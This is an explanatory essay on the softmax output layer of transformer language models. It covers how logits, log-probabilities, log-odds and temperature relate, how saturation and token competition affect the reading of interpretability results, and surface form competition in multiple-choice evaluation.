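# The softmax output layer and the interpretation of transformer activations

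## From activations to next-token probabilities

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A sampling program picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then repeats the computation. During each computation, the model's layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations represent and how they produce the output.

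Researchers often test such ideas by changing or isolating an activation and measuring the effect on the prediction. The last steps of a transformer are a linear map that gives every token a score, the logit, and a nonlinear function, the softmax, that converts the scores into probabilities. "The prediction" can therefore mean either the logits or the probabilities. Because of the softmax, an effect that looks simple in the logits can look abrupt in the probabilities, or disappear there.

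### From the residual stream to the logits

A transformer holds one vector $h$ for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions, so by the last layer the vector at the final position can reflect the whole text. The model predicts the next token from that one vector.

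First comes the final normalisation, which puts the vector on a standard scale. In the version called LayerNorm, the model subtracts the mean $\mu(h)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(h)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Other models, including Meta's Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which divides the entries by their root mean square without subtracting the mean (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

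Next the model multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row $u_y$ for each token $y$. The logit $z_y$ is the dot product of $u_y$ with the normalised vector. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a pseudocode reference for the architecture, notes that some models learn $W_U$ separately and others reuse the embedding matrix.

The two steps fit into one formula. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fold the gain, and for LayerNorm the mean subtraction, into the rows of the unembedding. Writing $\tilde u_y$ for the adjusted row and $b_y$ for the part that comes from the offset $\beta$ and does not depend on $h$,

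$$z_y = \frac{\tilde u_y \cdot h}{\sigma(h)} + b_y .$$

For RMSNorm, $\sigma(h)$ is the root mean square and $b_y$ is zero. The only nonlinear operation left before the softmax is the division by $\sigma(h)$, a single number that all tokens share. With $\sigma(h)$ fixed, the logits are linear in $h$ apart from the constants $b_y$. Elhage and colleagues rely on this when they omit layer normalisation from their analysis, on the grounds that one can merge it into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling".

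That scaling does have consequences. Doubling $h$ also doubles $\sigma(h)$, so every logit stays where it was. Geometrically, in the description that Ferrando and colleagues give, LayerNorm projects the vector onto a hyperplane and then rescales it to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, before the gain and offset apply. So a layer cannot make the model more confident just by lengthening the last residual vector; it has to change the vector's direction. (This complicates the attribution of a logit to individual layers, a problem that the section on attribution takes up.)

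### The softmax and the Boltzmann distribution

Logits can be negative, and they don't sum to anything in particular. The softmax makes them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The results are positive and sum to 1. They also keep the order of the logits, so the most probable token is the one with the largest logit.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.41, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 172.22. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006.

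The logarithm of the sum is the log-normaliser, here $\log 172.22 \approx 5.149$. (All logarithms are natural ones.) Taking logarithms on both sides of the softmax turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A log-probability is a logit minus the log-normaliser. According to *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the log-normaliser exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of tokens. With four tokens the gap is at most 1.386, and in the example it is 0.149 because A's term makes up most of the sum.

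Physicists had this formula long before there were neural networks. In statistical mechanics, a system at temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E_y$ with probability

$$p_y = \frac{e^{-E_y/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k e^{-E_k/T},$$

in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and $Z$ is its partition function. Setting $E_y = -z_y$ and $T = 1$ gives back the softmax exactly, an identification that *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses for classifiers in general. Logits act as negative energies, so a likely token is a low-energy state, and the denominator of the softmax is the partition function.

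The correspondence is exact for one prediction but not for longer texts. At a temperature other than 1, each token is still drawn from a Boltzmann distribution, but the partition function at each step depends on the tokens drawn so far. The distribution over whole texts is then generally not a Boltzmann distribution with the same temperature. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) defined the energy of a text as its negative log-probability at $T = 1$ and found that the mean energy can fall as the temperature rises, which can't happen in a Boltzmann system with fixed energies.

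Ludwig Boltzmann used the distribution in 1868, and J. Willard Gibbs gave it its textbook form in 1902. Statisticians reached the same expression through logistic regression, which models the probability of one of two outcomes. Extending it to more outcomes gives the softmax applied to linear scores. Around 1989, neural-network classifiers commonly applied a separate logistic function to each output, which keeps every output between 0 and 1 but does not make them sum to 1. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, instead proposed a "normalised exponential" over the whole output layer. He liked to call it softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

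### What the probabilities leave undetermined

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities alone. The proof takes one line:

$$\frac{e^{z_y + c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_y}}{e^c \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 15, 13, 11 and 10 therefore give the same four probabilities as 5, 3, 1 and 0, and only the log-normaliser changes, from 5.149 to 15.149. Software uses this to avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating.

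Differences between logits, on the other hand, have a definite meaning. Divide one softmax probability by another and the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i - z_j = \log\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

In the example, A's logit is 2 higher than B's, so A is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as B, whatever the logits of C and D are. When there are only two possible outcomes, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of the first outcome, which is where the word "logit" comes from. The term is slightly misleading for a large vocabulary, because a logit gives log-odds only relative to another logit.

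The same freedom exists one step earlier, in the unembedding. Adding one fixed vector to every row of $W_U$ shifts all logits by the same amount and changes no prediction. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, makes the equivalent point about the weight vectors of a classifier. A researcher who reads the row $u_y$ as "the direction for token $y$" is therefore relying partly on an arbitrary offset that training happened to give every row. This offset cancels in the difference $u_i - u_j$ between two rows.

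A common remedy is to subtract the average row from every row, which makes the logits average zero. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, does this by default when it loads a model, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) explains why the softmax output stays the same. The zero average is only a convention, so the subtraction does not recover a true level of the logits.

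Some training objectives depend on the constant shared by all the logits. One example adds a penalty called z-loss, $\lambda(\log Z - c)^2$, which holds the log-normaliser $\log Z$ near a target $c$. Google's language model PaLM used it to make training more stable. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that a common shift of the logits changes this penalty directly but has no effect on the ordinary prediction loss. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses the same freedom to let a classifier's log-normaliser define how probable the input itself is. The common level of the logits may therefore carry information in a particular model if a training objective gave it a role, but the next-token probabilities cannot reveal it.

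### Temperature

A user who wants more or less varied text can divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_y(T) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the distribution that the model learned to produce. Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the differences between them, unlike adding the same constant to each. The difference of 2 between A and B becomes 1 at $T = 2$ and 4 at $T = 0.5$. Token A then has a probability of about 0.631 at $T = 2$ and 0.982 at $T = 0.5$, but the order of the tokens never changes.

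As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the token with the largest logit, or splits equally if several tie. As $T$ grows without bound, every one of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary approaches the probability $1/V$. The textbook's exercises include a useful detail about this second limit. With $\bar z$ for the mean logit, at high temperature

$$p_y(T) \approx \frac{1}{V} + \frac{z_y - \bar z}{V T},$$

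so the probabilities become nearly linear in the logits. At $T = 10$ the formula puts A at 0.319, and the exact value is 0.323. The curvature of the softmax therefore matters most when the logits are far apart relative to the temperature, which is the normal situation for a model that has a clear favourite.

Arnold and colleagues varied the temperature of Pythia 70M, a very small open research model, on one prompt and sampled 20,480 ten-token continuations at each temperature. They found two sharp changes in the distribution of texts, at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5. Below the first, the output was nearly the same every time; between the two, it was varied but sensible; above the second, it looked random. These values probably don't carry over to larger models, or even to other prompts.

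### What training asks of the logits

The training text supplies the correct next token at every position, and the standard loss is the negative log-probability that the model gave to it. This is the cross-entropy loss. For a correct token $y$ it equals

$$L = -\log p_y = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y .$$

If A is the correct token in the example, the loss is 0.149. If it is D, the loss is 5.149. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. With A correct, the derivatives are about $-0.138$, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. Training lowers the loss by moving the logits in the direction opposite to these derivatives, so it raises A's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The derivatives sum to zero because softmax is shift-invariant, so cross-entropy doesn't push the logits' common level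 up or down.

Usually more than one continuation is reasonable. Let $q$ be the true distribution of next tokens after a given text and $p$ the model's. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of the two distributions, $H(q,p) = -\sum_y q_y \log p_y$. Its lowest possible value is the entropy $H(q) = -\sum_y q_y \log q_y$, which the model reaches only when $p = q$. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

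$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = H(q,p) - H(q) = \sum_y q_y \log \frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. The divergence from the example distribution at $T = 1$ to the distribution for the same logits at $T = 2$ is 0.149, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.220. The first figure matches A's loss only by coincidence. Interpretability researchers who use KL divergence to compare a model's output before and after an intervention therefore have to choose a direction.

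A perfect predictor would have logits $z_y = \log q_y + c$, where $c$ can be any constant. Training thus moves the logits towards the log-probabilities of real text, up to that constant. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding. At best, its logits approximate the log-likelihoods of word pairs, so it can learn, for instance, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

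### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers report the output of a model as a logit, a centred logit, a log-probability, a logit difference or a log-odds, and sometimes switch between them without much comment. For the four tokens the values are:

| Token | Logit | Centred logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds against all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.75 | 0.862 | −0.149 | 1.83 |
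| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.117 | −2.149 | −2.02 |
| C | 1 | −1.25 | 0.016 | −4.149 | −4.13 |
| D | 0 | −2.25 | 0.006 | −5.149 | −5.14 |

The centred logit is the logit minus the mean logit over the vocabulary, which is 2.25 here. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for disabled layers, centres all its logits this way before measuring anything. The free constant cancels, so the centred logit equals the logarithm of the ratio of $p_y$ to the geometric mean of all the probabilities. In a real vocabulary, the geometric mean depends heavily on the thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing.

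The log-odds of a token against all others compares it with the sum of its rivals:

$$\log\frac{p_y}{1 - p_y} = z_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}$$

For A this is $5 - 3.17 = 1.83$. The other tokens with the highest logits make up most of the sum, so tokens with very low logits hardly affect it unless there are very many of them. For an unlikely token, the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability, as the rows for C and D show. For a likely token, the two differ because the log-probability can't rise above 0, while the log-odds can grow indefinitely.

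The logit difference between two tokens depends only on their two logits. In this example, the difference between A and B is 2, which is also the log-odds of A against B alone. The log-odds of A against all other tokens is 1.83, so "log-odds" is ambiguous unless the alternative is stated. The gap between the two values can be much larger in a large vocabulary with many plausible tokens.

The distinctions matter most when another token's logit changes. Suppose an intervention raises D's logit from 0 to 3 and changes no other logit. A's logit is still 5 and its difference from B is still 2. But A's centred logit falls from 2.75 to 2, its log-probability from −0.149 to −0.254, its log-odds against all other tokens from 1.83 to 1.24, and its probability from 0.862 to 0.776. Whether the intervention appears to affect A therefore depends on which quantity the researcher reports.

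Murphy and Brostow added vectors to a model's activations to steer it towards particular words, and compared their predictions for the logits of many words with the observed changes in log-probability. Each observed change is the change in the word's logit minus the change in the log-normaliser, which is the same for every word under a given intervention. They removed this shared term by subtracting averages before making the comparison.

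### A choice of scale

With the normalisation scale $\sigma(h)$ held fixed, adding a vector $\delta$ to the last residual vector changes the logit of token $y$ by $\tilde u_y \cdot \delta / \sigma(h)$, whatever else the residual stream contains, and the effects of two such additions sum. The effect on the probability of $y$ also depends on all the other logits. The probability can fall even when the logit of $y$ rises, if the logit of another likely token rises more. It can also barely change because it was already close to 0 or 1, which is called saturation.

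After normalisation, the map from activations to logits is linear, while the softmax is not. For many purposes, this is a strong argument for working with logits. But the training loss depends on the probabilities, which also determine the text the model produces. An additive pattern in the logits might have no effect on the model's behaviour, and a pattern that appears only in the probabilities might come from the softmax and have no counterpart in the activations. This leaves open which scale to use when looking for structure.

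## How the softmax hides changes in the logits

Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by more than forty percentage points or by almost nothing. The increase depends on the probabilities beforehand, and the derivative of the softmax gives the exact relation.

### The derivative

The log-probability of token $i$ is $z_i - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A small increase in the logit $z_j$ affects the first term only if $j$ and $i$ are the same token. It always raises the log-normaliser, at the rate $e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just $p_j$. Writing $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ for a term that is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise,

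$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j .$$

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so multiplying by $p_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j\right).$$

A token's probability therefore rises with its own logit at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and falls with another token's logit at the rate $p_i p_j$. For the four tokens of the previous section, with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rates are:

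| Change in the probability of | per unit of A's logit | per unit of B's logit | per unit of C's logit | per unit of D's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.862) | 0.119 | −0.101 | −0.014 | −0.005 |
| B (0.117) | −0.101 | 0.103 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| C (0.016) | −0.014 | −0.002 | 0.016 | −0.0001 |
| D (0.006) | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.0001 | 0.006 |

Apart from rounding, each row sums to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and each column sums to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Raising B's logit lowers A's probability almost as fast as it raises B's, since nearly all the probability B gains comes from A.

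An intervention on a model's activations usually moves every logit at once. For small changes $\Delta z$,

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big).$$

A token's probability rises only if its logit gains more than the average logit does, where the average weights each token by its current probability. With the normalisation scale $\sigma(h)$ held fixed, the direction in the residual stream that raises $p_i$ fastest is $\tilde u_i - \sum_j p_j \tilde u_j$, the token's unembedding row minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. Because that average changes with the prediction, the best direction for raising a probability varies from text to text, while the best direction for raising the logit difference between two tokens is always $\tilde u_i - \tilde u_j$.

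### Saturation

With only two tokens, the probability of the first depends on the logit difference $d$ alone: $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $d=0$ and shrinks towards zero on both sides. Four steps of the same size look like this:

| Logit difference | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
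| −1 to 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

If the normalisation scale stays fixed, adding the same vector to the last residual vector can produce each of the four steps. The table also applies to larger vocabularies if $d$ stands for the log-odds of a token against all others, because adding 2 to the token's logit while the other logits stay the same raises those log-odds by exactly 2. Adding 2 to a single logit therefore cannot raise that token's probability by more than about 46 percentage points.

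Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same increase of 2 in the logits can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the baseline. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the change in the output. Their example uses GPT-2 medium, a small older language model, and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". When they plotted the results by layer, the logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, but the probability jumped there and was flat after layer 18. Someone who saw only the probabilities could easily conclude that the model finds the answer at layer 17, when that layer only moved the accumulated logit difference through the range where probability rises steeply.

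Saturation also affects methods that use gradients. At a probability of 0.998, the slope $p(1-p)$ is about 0.002, less than a hundredth of its maximum, and it is equally small at a probability of 0.002. A method that scores each part of a model by the gradient of the output probability will give nearly every part a score close to zero when the model is confident. The log-probability has slope $1-p$, so it flattens only near the top. (This is why the training loss, which uses log-probabilities, still pushes hard on a correct token whose probability is tiny.)

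In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest crop of a picture that an image classifier could still recognise, keeping the most predictive crop at each step. Saturation made the probabilities of little use for ranking, because several crops had values very close to 100%. The researchers instead ranked the crops by the log-odds of the correct class against all others, because log-odds have no upper limit.

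Their main result was still a difference in probabilities, though. They measured a "recognition gap", the drop in the correct class's probability from the smallest recognisable crop to the best of the crops one step smaller, and found an average of 0.99 on a set of natural images. A probability gap can't exceed 1, so the measure hardly distinguishes a large drop in log-odds from one twice as large. A fall from 5 to −5 gives a gap of 0.987, and a fall from 10 to −10 gives 0.9999. The result supports their claim that the classifier fails abruptly, but it doesn't show how much evidence each lost strip of the image carried.

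### Competition between tokens

In the four-token example, raising B's logit from 3 to 6 lowers A's probability from 0.862 to 0.267, even though A's logit stays at 5. If a researcher disables one part of a model and sees the same drop, the drop alone doesn't show that the part was raising A's logit. It may only have been lowering B's.

If one logit $z_j$ rises by an amount $a$ and the others stay where they are, the softmax divides the probability of every other token by the same factor:

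$$1 + p_j\,(e^{a} - 1)$$

For B, with $p_j = 0.117$ and $a = 3$, the factor is 3.23. Dividing by it lowers the probability of A from 0.862 to 0.267, C from 0.016 to 0.005 and D from 0.006 to 0.002. A is still $e^4 \approx 55$ times as probable as C, so comparing A with uninvolved tokens shows that A was not singled out.

The factor also determines when a change in one logit barely affects the other probabilities. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million by 3 lowers the other probabilities by about 0.002%. The logit has to rise by nearly 14 to halve them. Lowering an unlikely token's logit affects them even less, because it can free up at most the probability the token already had. If D's logit drops from 0 to −10, A's probability rises only from 0.862 to 0.867, although D's log-probability falls by about 10. A component that strongly suppresses thousands of unsuitable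 tokens may therefore barely change the probabilities of the likely ones.

An increase in log-probability is ambiguous too. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a name's log-probability can rise because its own logit rises or because the logits of the closest competing tokens fall, and these two changes probably involve different mechanisms.

Even the full set of probabilities before and after an intervention can't show which logits changed. Raising B's logit by 3 gives the same distribution as lowering those of A, C and D by 3, because the two resulting sets of logits differ only by a constant. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "one token rose" is a much simpler description than "49,999 tokens fell by the same amount", and centred logits match it closely, since raising one logit by 3 raises the mean by only 0.00006. The choice of description matters more with four tokens, or when an intervention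 changes the logits of half the vocabulary.

### Outcomes spread over several tokens

The outcome of interest is often a meaning that several tokens can express. Suppose two synonyms each have a logit of 4, and a third token with a different meaning has a logit of 4.5. The third token is the most probable, at 0.452 against 0.274 for each synonym, but the synonyms together have a probability of 0.548. A program that always picks the most probable token will output the third token, even though the synonyms' meaning is more probable.

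For a set $S$ of tokens, the log-odds against everything outside the set are

$$\log\frac{P(S)}{1-P(S)} = \log\sum_{i\in S} e^{z_i} - \log\sum_{j\notin S} e^{z_j},$$

a difference between two log-sum-exp terms. Funke and colleagues derive this formula for pictures that fit several of their classifier's categories: a photograph of a ship, for example, could count as an aircraft carrier, a container ship, a fireboat or a lifeboat. In the synonym example the first term is $4 + \log 2 \approx 4.69$ and the second is 4.5, so the log-odds are 0.19 in favour of the synonyms.

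Unlike a logit difference, the log-odds of a set of synonyms are not linear in the activation. Raising either synonym's logit by 2 adds 1.43 to the log-odds, but raising both by 2 adds only 2, rather than the 2.87 expected if the effects were additive. The gradient depends on an average of the unembedding rows in the set, weighted by each token's share of the set's probability, and on a similar average for the tokens outside. When one synonym becomes more probable than another, the direction that best promotes the shared meaning therefore turns towards the more probable synonym's unembedding row.

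The log-odds are close to linear when one token dominates inside the set and another dominates outside it, because each log-sum-exp term is then close to a single logit. A researcher can also restore linearity by averaging the logits in the set, but this gives equal weight to the usual word and a synonym that the model would almost never use.

Other researchers sum the probabilities. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026), a study of how models learn grammatical relations, adds up the probabilities of all words in the appropriate category at a masked position. This sum stays the same when probability shifts between words in the category, but changes in the logits still barely affect it when it is near 0 or 1.

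Longer phrases raise the same problem. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an invented medical example in which a model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt without changing its information shifts these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent response stays at 0.60. This total is easy to calculate once someone has listed the phrases that count as urgent, but listing those phrases is difficult in practice. Each phrase's probability is also a product over its tokens, so it involves several successive softmaxes, one per token.

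### Surface form competition

The best-known demonstration of this effect is *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021), which argued that the usual way of scoring multiple-choice tests underestimated language models. The tester gave the model a question, computed the probability of each listed option as a continuation, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is just as good an answer but is not listed. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so an option such as "puddle" can score higher.

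Their remedy compares two log-probabilities for each option $y$:

$$\log P(y \mid \text{question}) - \log P(y \mid \text{short neutral phrase})$$

The neutral phrase might be "because" or "? the answer is:". An unusual wording has a low probability after both texts, so much of the penalty for being unusual cancels, and the difference measures how much the question raised the option. This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Holtzman and colleagues applied it to eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models without further training. On 16 test sets it was the best method or tied for best in 62.5% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy in per cent on five of the sets was:

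| Test set | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The 25-point gain on OpenBookQA from rescoring the same model does not prove that removing competition between wordings caused the improvement, because the PMI score also corrects for options that are common for other reasons. To isolate the effect of competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions. They put each reason ("it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM") first and scored "the bar closed" as the continuation, rather than scoring the reasons as continuations of "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same string for every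 option, so no wording competes with another.

In a worked example, reversing the order had the effect the theory predicts. In the original order, the log-probabilities of "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" were about −16 and −20, so the first was roughly 55 times as probable even though the two answers mean nearly the same thing. In the reversed order, the log-probability of the fixed continuation was about −12 with either version.

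The results for the whole test set are weaker evidence than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse than the PMI score. But reversing the questions improved the accuracy of raw probability for only four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the PMI score reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural. That may well be right, but if so, the control changed more than the competition.

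*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to bound the effect without listing synonyms. Unlisted synonyms can together hold at most the probability that remains after adding up the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, competition cannot have changed the answer. For instance, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10, and giving all of it to "puddle" would raise it only to 0.45.

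In tests of six models on three sets of questions, showing the options in the prompt nearly removed the competition. For models trained to follow instructions, a prompt with lettered options and two worked examples left at most 5% of questions where competition could have affected the answer. Yet accuracy did not reliably improve. Two of the models trained only to predict text, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the listed options had the least probability. The PMI score helped whenever the prompt did not show the options, but it generally reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

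Because probabilities sum to 1, wordings compete whenever a model gives probability to more than one of them. These experiments suggest that this competition rarely changes test results for models that can use a list of options. The models are old, but the scoring choices are still in use. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the PMI score to three benchmarks, including OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared evaluation methods by how steadily and consistently they tracked models during training. Scoring each answer's full text without showing the alternatives worked better for small models, and lettered options became increasingly competitive for larger ones.

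### Recovering the logits from the probabilities

These distortions lose no information in exact arithmetic. Each log-probability is the logit minus the log-normaliser, which is the same for every token, so subtracting the mean log-probability from each one gives the centred logits. In the four-token example, the mean log-probability is −2.899, so A's centred logit is $-0.149 + 2.899 = 2.75$, as before.

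Rounding the probabilities can lose information about the logits. Rounding the four probabilities to two decimal places gives 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, and the logit difference between C and D then comes out as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ instead of 1. With one decimal place, C and D both become zero, and their logits can't be recovered.

Numerical rounding also hides changes in the logits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, which corresponds to log-odds above roughly 6.2. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the log-odds limit is about 17.3. Rounding affects very small probabilities much less, because these formats keep a roughly constant relative precision down to extremely small values. With two tokens and a logit difference of 10, bfloat16 stores the larger probability as 1, so a researcher who saved only that probability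 can't recover the difference. The smaller probability, about 0.000045, still gives the difference to within about 0.004.

Truncated outputs also lose information. Suppose an interface returns only the two most likely tokens, A at 0.862 and B at 0.117. The difference between their logits is still 2. The log-odds of A against all other tokens are still 1.83, because they depend only on A's probability. The remaining 0.022 is the combined probability of C and D, but how it is divided between them is unknown, so neither token's logit can be recovered. No token's centred logit can be recovered either, because centring requires the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. If the interface also rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, A's becomes 0.881. The difference between the logits of A and B is still 2, but A's log-odds against all other tokens now appear to be 2 instead of 1.83.

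## Why adding logits combines evidence

Two independent clues that favour the same answer justify more confidence than either clue alone, and adding them on the log-odds scale combines them correctly. A transformer's layers also add their contributions to the logits, as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. The network can therefore combine evidence with little computation, which is the main theoretical reason to treat logits as its natural scale.

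### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Let $Y$ be an event, such as the next token being "Italy", and let $A$ be a piece of information. Bayes' rule for odds is

$$\frac{P(Y\mid A)}{P(\neg Y\mid A)} = \frac{P(Y)}{P(\neg Y)} \times \frac{P(A\mid Y)}{P(A\mid \neg Y)} .$$

Write $\ell_0$ for the log-odds of $Y$ before any information (the prior) and $\ell_A$ for the log-odds given $A$. The logarithm of the last fraction is then $\ell_A - \ell_0$, the amount by which $A$ moved the log-odds. Now add a second source $B$, and suppose that $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent: once the outcome is known, learning $A$ gives no further information about $B$. This must hold both when $Y$ is true and when it is false. The two fractions then multiply, so their logarithms add:

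$$\ell_{AB} = \ell_0 + (\ell_A - \ell_0) + (\ell_B - \ell_0) = \ell_A + \ell_B - \ell_0 .$$

With $n$ sources, the combined log-odds are $\sum_i \ell_i - (n-1)\,\ell_0$. Each source's log-odds $\ell_i$ already include the prior log-odds $\ell_0$, so we subtract $\ell_0$ once for every source beyond the first.

If two sources each give odds of 2:1 and the prior is even, the prior log-odds are zero, so adding the sources' log-odds gives combined odds of 4:1, a probability of 0.80. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.67, the same as one source alone. Adding the log-odds of ten such sources would give odds of 1,024:1.

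The prior term matters when the prior odds aren't 1:1. Suppose each of two sources, taken alone, gives odds of 2:1. If the prior odds were also 2:1, neither source adds evidence, and the formula correctly gives 2:1, whereas adding the logits without the prior term would give 4:1. If the prior odds were 1:4, each source multiplies them by 8, so together they give 16:1, a probability of 0.94.

For a whole vocabulary the same argument gives

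$$\log P(y\mid A,B) = \log P(y\mid A) + \log P(y\mid B) - \log P(y) + \text{constant},$$

provided that $A$ and $B$ are independent given each possible next token. The constant is the same for all tokens, so the softmax removes it. A network can also avoid the correction for the prior if one component supplies $\log P(y)$ and every other component supplies only the change that its own information justifies.

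### Product and mixture

Adding log-probabilities and renormalising multiplies the distributions. This is a product of experts:

$$p(y) = \frac{\prod_m p_m(y)}{\sum_k \prod_m p_m(k)}$$

Averaging the probabilities instead gives a mixture, $p(y) = \sum_m w_m\, p_m(y)$, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose one source favours countries, another favours things connected with the Colosseum, and the three possible tokens have equal prior probability:

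| | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source favouring countries | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Source favouring the Colosseum | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Product | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Mixture | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The product of the two sources' probabilities identifies the answer, which neither source can do alone. A low probability from one source is enough to keep a token's product low, which *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process* (2014) describes as a veto. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) points out that the product of many vague experts can be sharp. By contrast, a mixture can never be more concentrated than its most concentrated component.

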